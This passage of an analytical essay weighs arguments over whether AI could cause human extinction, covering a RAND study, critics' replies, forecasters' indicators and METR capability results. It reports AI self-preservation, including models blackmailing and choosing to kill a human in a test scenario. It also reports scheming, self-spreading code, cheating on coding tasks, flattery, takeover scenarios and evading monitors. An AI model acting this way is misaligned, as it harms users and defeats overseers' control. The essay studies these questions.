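One limit of the study is that the researchers mostly examined one route at a time, though they point out that an attacker could combine several and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Another is that the word "conclusively" makes their hypothesis easy to defend, since even a scenario with a 30% chance of killing everyone would not refute it.

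Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone but "not absurd" to say it could. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics, all of which would also help against human attackers.

### The reply that RAND covered only known routes

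The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only these three routes. It also objected that the team members were trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves.

The objection is fair, since showing that nuclear war would leave survivors is not evidence about methods nobody has named. But the four requirements may apply to those methods too. An AI would still have to make the unknown weapon, avoid being stopped, and keep its own machines running afterward. A proponent who relies on unknown methods should therefore say which requirements those methods would avoid.

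The Observatory's other objection is that an AI could take control first, as human conquerors do, and then kill everyone by any method, over any length of time. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in order to win. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. In the comments, someone defending the article added that such an AI would have billions of years to kill everyone.

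If an AI could take control, the isolated communities that troubled RAND's team would be much less of a problem for it. But the Dutch surrendered to an enemy with soldiers and officials to occupy the country, and most Dutch people could expect to survive. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have less reason to give up. Assuming a takeover makes the killing easier to believe, but the takeover then needs its own evidence.

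The Observatory concedes that calculation would do little to prove or disprove such a takeover, and calls this "an inherently frustrating property" of the subject. One reader objected that an AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that the natural first step was to offer a counterexample to RAND's conclusion. The defender replied that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, as has happened in many genocides. This is a method, but it again assumes that the AI is already in control.

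The Observatory also objects that RAND's pathogen scenario requires capable robots, when an AI could hire people. But according to The Sociable, the RAND report says an AI would need either human help or robots. Robots would matter more later, because the pathogen would also be killing the hired helpers.

### Testing a theory about motives

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues dispute the reasons for expecting the hostile motive that RAND's team took for granted. They apply the label "functionally unfalsifiable" to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that current training methods will give AI preferences very different from ours. They do not argue that a superintelligence would lack a means of killing us, and they accept that enhanced humans could eventually be able to defeat everyone else easily. Despite its title, the essay therefore does not support Marcus's complaint about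 the missing method of killing.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of misbehaviour:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote self-spreading computer programs and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
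- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour, unlike the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues think the behaviour looks human, and add that it is rare.

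The two sides are comparing the theory with different rivals:

strength of the evidence = P(this misbehaviour | alien drives) / P(this misbehaviour | rival theory)

The evidence on this list is much more likely if AI's motives are alien than if AI is easy to make nice. But it is probably about as likely, or more so, if AI picks up human drives from human writing. So the list is a good reason not to be complacent, but it does little to show that AI's motives are alien.

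Behaviour unlike any human's would be better evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models act strangely when people give them bizarre inputs designed to break their training. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate in an environment full of such inputs. That is a good reason not to use the strange behaviour to predict how a superintelligence would act, but the behaviour may still be evidence about what training has produced, just as a stress test can reveal a crack in a bridge that will never carry that load.

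If someone objects that people rarely catch AI plotting to kill everyone, a proponent can answer that an AI too weak to win has good reason not to try. But if the proponent also counts visible plots as confirmation, nothing could count against the theory. They could avoid this by saying how capable AI would have to be before they expected to see failed attempts.

The Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay includes several better replies. One reader argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them beforehand. The same reader complained that when researchers do demonstrate a dangerous behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as a toy. It is fair to ask critics which demonstration they would accept. But the need to reason ahead does not answer the main charge. Barnett and colleagues are asking which tests the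 theory of alien drives has passed. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave under an untried load because their theory has passed many other tests.

Another reader called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. This is a strong defense of the extinction argument in general, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which, as someone pointed out, relies on alien preferences.

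Another dispute was about Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between training and natural selection. Barnett and colleagues think it fails because natural selection can change only genes, which contain little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral, and say the child will reliably come to agree. A reader replied that developers make these adjustments using a simple scoring rule, which would easily fit into DNA, and that they choose the rule largely by feel. Both points can be true, because developers can change a network in very fine detail without being able to specify in detail what they want it to become.

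Yudkowsky and Soares think people will have only one chance to get AI's goals right, because an AI that can kill everyone will never give them another. In the essay, Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long continuum between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, is hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to spend time at similar levels of power, where people can find and fix problems. One reader objected that early humans were more intelligent than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until *Homo sapiens* suddenly did. Evidence about how quickly AI passes through the middle of the range would help settle this disagreement.

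Proponents sometimes say that their theory has already made successful predictions, because AI now games its tests as they said it would. One commenter objected that researchers had seen this kind of behaviour before Yudkowsky began to write about the subject. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A theory gains little support from predicting something that researchers have already seen.

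### What would change forecasters' minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for observations that would bring the two sides closer together. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The worried participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other specialists, many of them suggested by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

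The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy tiny, for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the worried group said they had changed their estimates because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

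In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried and sceptical groups understood each other fairly well and could summarise each other's arguments. But a reader of the report noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

The sceptics often argued that killing everyone is hard. To see how much of the disagreement this explained, the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which an attack could do without reaching remote survivors. The sceptics' median was 1% and the worried group's was 32%. The sceptics thought this was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing everyone probably mattered to them. But the groups remained far apart, so most of their disagreement must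 have been about something else.

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 indicators, most of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers selected the most promising and asked how likely each was and how it would change people's estimates. These are median answers for some of them:

| Indicator | Worried group: chance it happens | Worried group: risk if it does / doesn't | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does / doesn't |
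|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of giving AI safe goals | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
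| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The second indicator in the table is the most relevant to the dispute over method, because it concerns whether any technology could kill everyone. It was among the most informative for the sceptics. Their median estimate would be about four times as high if it happened as if it did not. The median worried forecaster would not change their estimate at all. This fits what proponents say about placeholder examples. Their confidence does not depend on anyone identifying a deadly technology, perhaps because they expect a superintelligence to find its own. Work like RAND's is therefore more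 likely to change critics' minds than proponents'. If RAND's team is right about greenhouse gases, a technology that could kill everyone may already exist.

The worried group would respond most to progress on AI's goals, which would hardly affect the sceptics. Of the indicators that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted changed their minds.

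Only a few indicators would be likely to narrow the gap. The best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers illustrate this with one sceptic and one worried participant, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found these abilities, the gap would widen to 30.3 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried. If they did not, it would shrink to 19.2. The pair's combined estimate gave the finding a 22.2% chance, so

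expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%.

This doesn't show that the two sides are immune to evidence. Confident people should expect most evidence to change their estimates little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, cannot consistently expect a 20% chance of learning something that will raise their estimate to 1%, because the estimate would then already have to be at least 0.2%. How far they would move after a surprise matters more for falsifiability, and the median sceptic said that the METR finding would raise their estimate tenfold.

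The participants did not always know whether an observation should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The researchers asked twice about AI causing two disasters in a row, the second much worse than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant put the risk after such disasters at 37%, well above the group's usual estimate. In forecasts that took about an hour, the median was 17%, well below it. Disasters would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into controlling it. If people wait until after a disaster to decide which effect matters more, either side could claim that the disaster confirms its view.

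### Which indicators have come true

At least one of the indicators appears to have been met already. It was that AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, by 2030. The proof of that hypothesis with AI in November 2026 fits the wording. The worried group had given the indicator only a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, so both should have been surprised. But they had also said that it would hardly change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The proof is evidence about AI's capability, and both groups already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100.

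Most of the other indicators run until 2030, and some depend on panels that have yet to give a verdict. The researchers recruited the sceptics from an earlier tournament, held in 2022. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to that tournament found in September 2025 that superforecasters and specialists had both badly underestimated AI's progress. On average, the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to test results that AI went on to achieve.

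This affects how much weight to give the sceptics' low estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that a long, complicated argument that fails to persuade people selected for their good predictions is probably not a good one. But superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political questions that were settled within about two years, and they seem to have been much worse at forecasting AI. Their mistake was about AI's capabilities, though, so it gives less reason to distrust their view that killing everyone is hard. The specialists made the same kind of mistake, so it does not show that their extinction estimates are right either.

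### Evidence that both sides could accept in advance

Someone who bets on extinction can never collect, so two readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay discussed a bet that would pay the believer in advance. The sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately, and the other reader would repay $2,000, adjusted for growth in share prices, if the world was still carrying on as usual at the end of 2034. They had not agreed on final terms. Accepting the $1,000 makes sense only for someone who thinks there is at least an even chance that by then they will not have to repay or will no longer care about money. But the reader who would accept it expected either death or enormous abundance, and the bet would not distinguish between them. It would test a forecast of when AI transforms the world, but provide little evidence about whether AI kills us.

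Much of the evidence people cite has the same problem. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a rate of about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

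The growth in METR's time horizons is some evidence against the view that AI will not become much more capable. If time horizons had stopped growing, proponents should have become less confident in step one. But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so the result does not show whether an AI could run a laboratory or a power station, or whether any route would kill everyone. A model that fails half the time would also be bad at carrying out a secret plan, because a single failure might expose it.

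Both sides therefore need to say which premise an observation bears on. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly separates disagreements about definitions, facts, causes and morals in debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) suggest borrowing warning signs from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Their co-author Alvin Moon also worked on RAND's extinction study.

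The table below lists some possible observations of this kind. To use them, critics and proponents would have to agree beforehand on thresholds, dates, and who would judge the result. Ball has done part of this by saying he would support a ban if AI could master molecular engineering overnight.

| Premise | Critics should become more worried if | Proponents should become less worried if |
|---|---|---|
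| Capability | AI reliably completes year-long projects in many fields, including ones that need physical experiments | The length of tasks AI can complete stops growing for several years, although companies keep spending more |
| Motive | Models in ordinary use repeatedly pursue goals that nobody gave them, and hide this from their developers | Researchers learn to detect hidden goals that colleagues have planted in test models, and find none in the models companies release |
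| Means: new technology | AI shortens ten years of laboratory work to a few weeks | AI becomes far better at theory, but laboratory work takes nearly as long as before |
| Means: leaving no survivors | Independent experts examine a route in confidence and agree that an AI could use it to kill everyone | Experts find that all the known routes, including RAND's climate route, would fail for a reason that also applies to unnamed ones |
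| Means: running without people | Robots operate and repair power stations and chip factories with no human help | Power stations and chip factories still need many human workers long after AI can do most office jobs |
| Human defences | In realistic exercises, AI recruits helpers and evades both human and AI monitors, and each new generation does so more often | Monitors catch nearly every attempt, and continue to do so as the AI they are watching improves |
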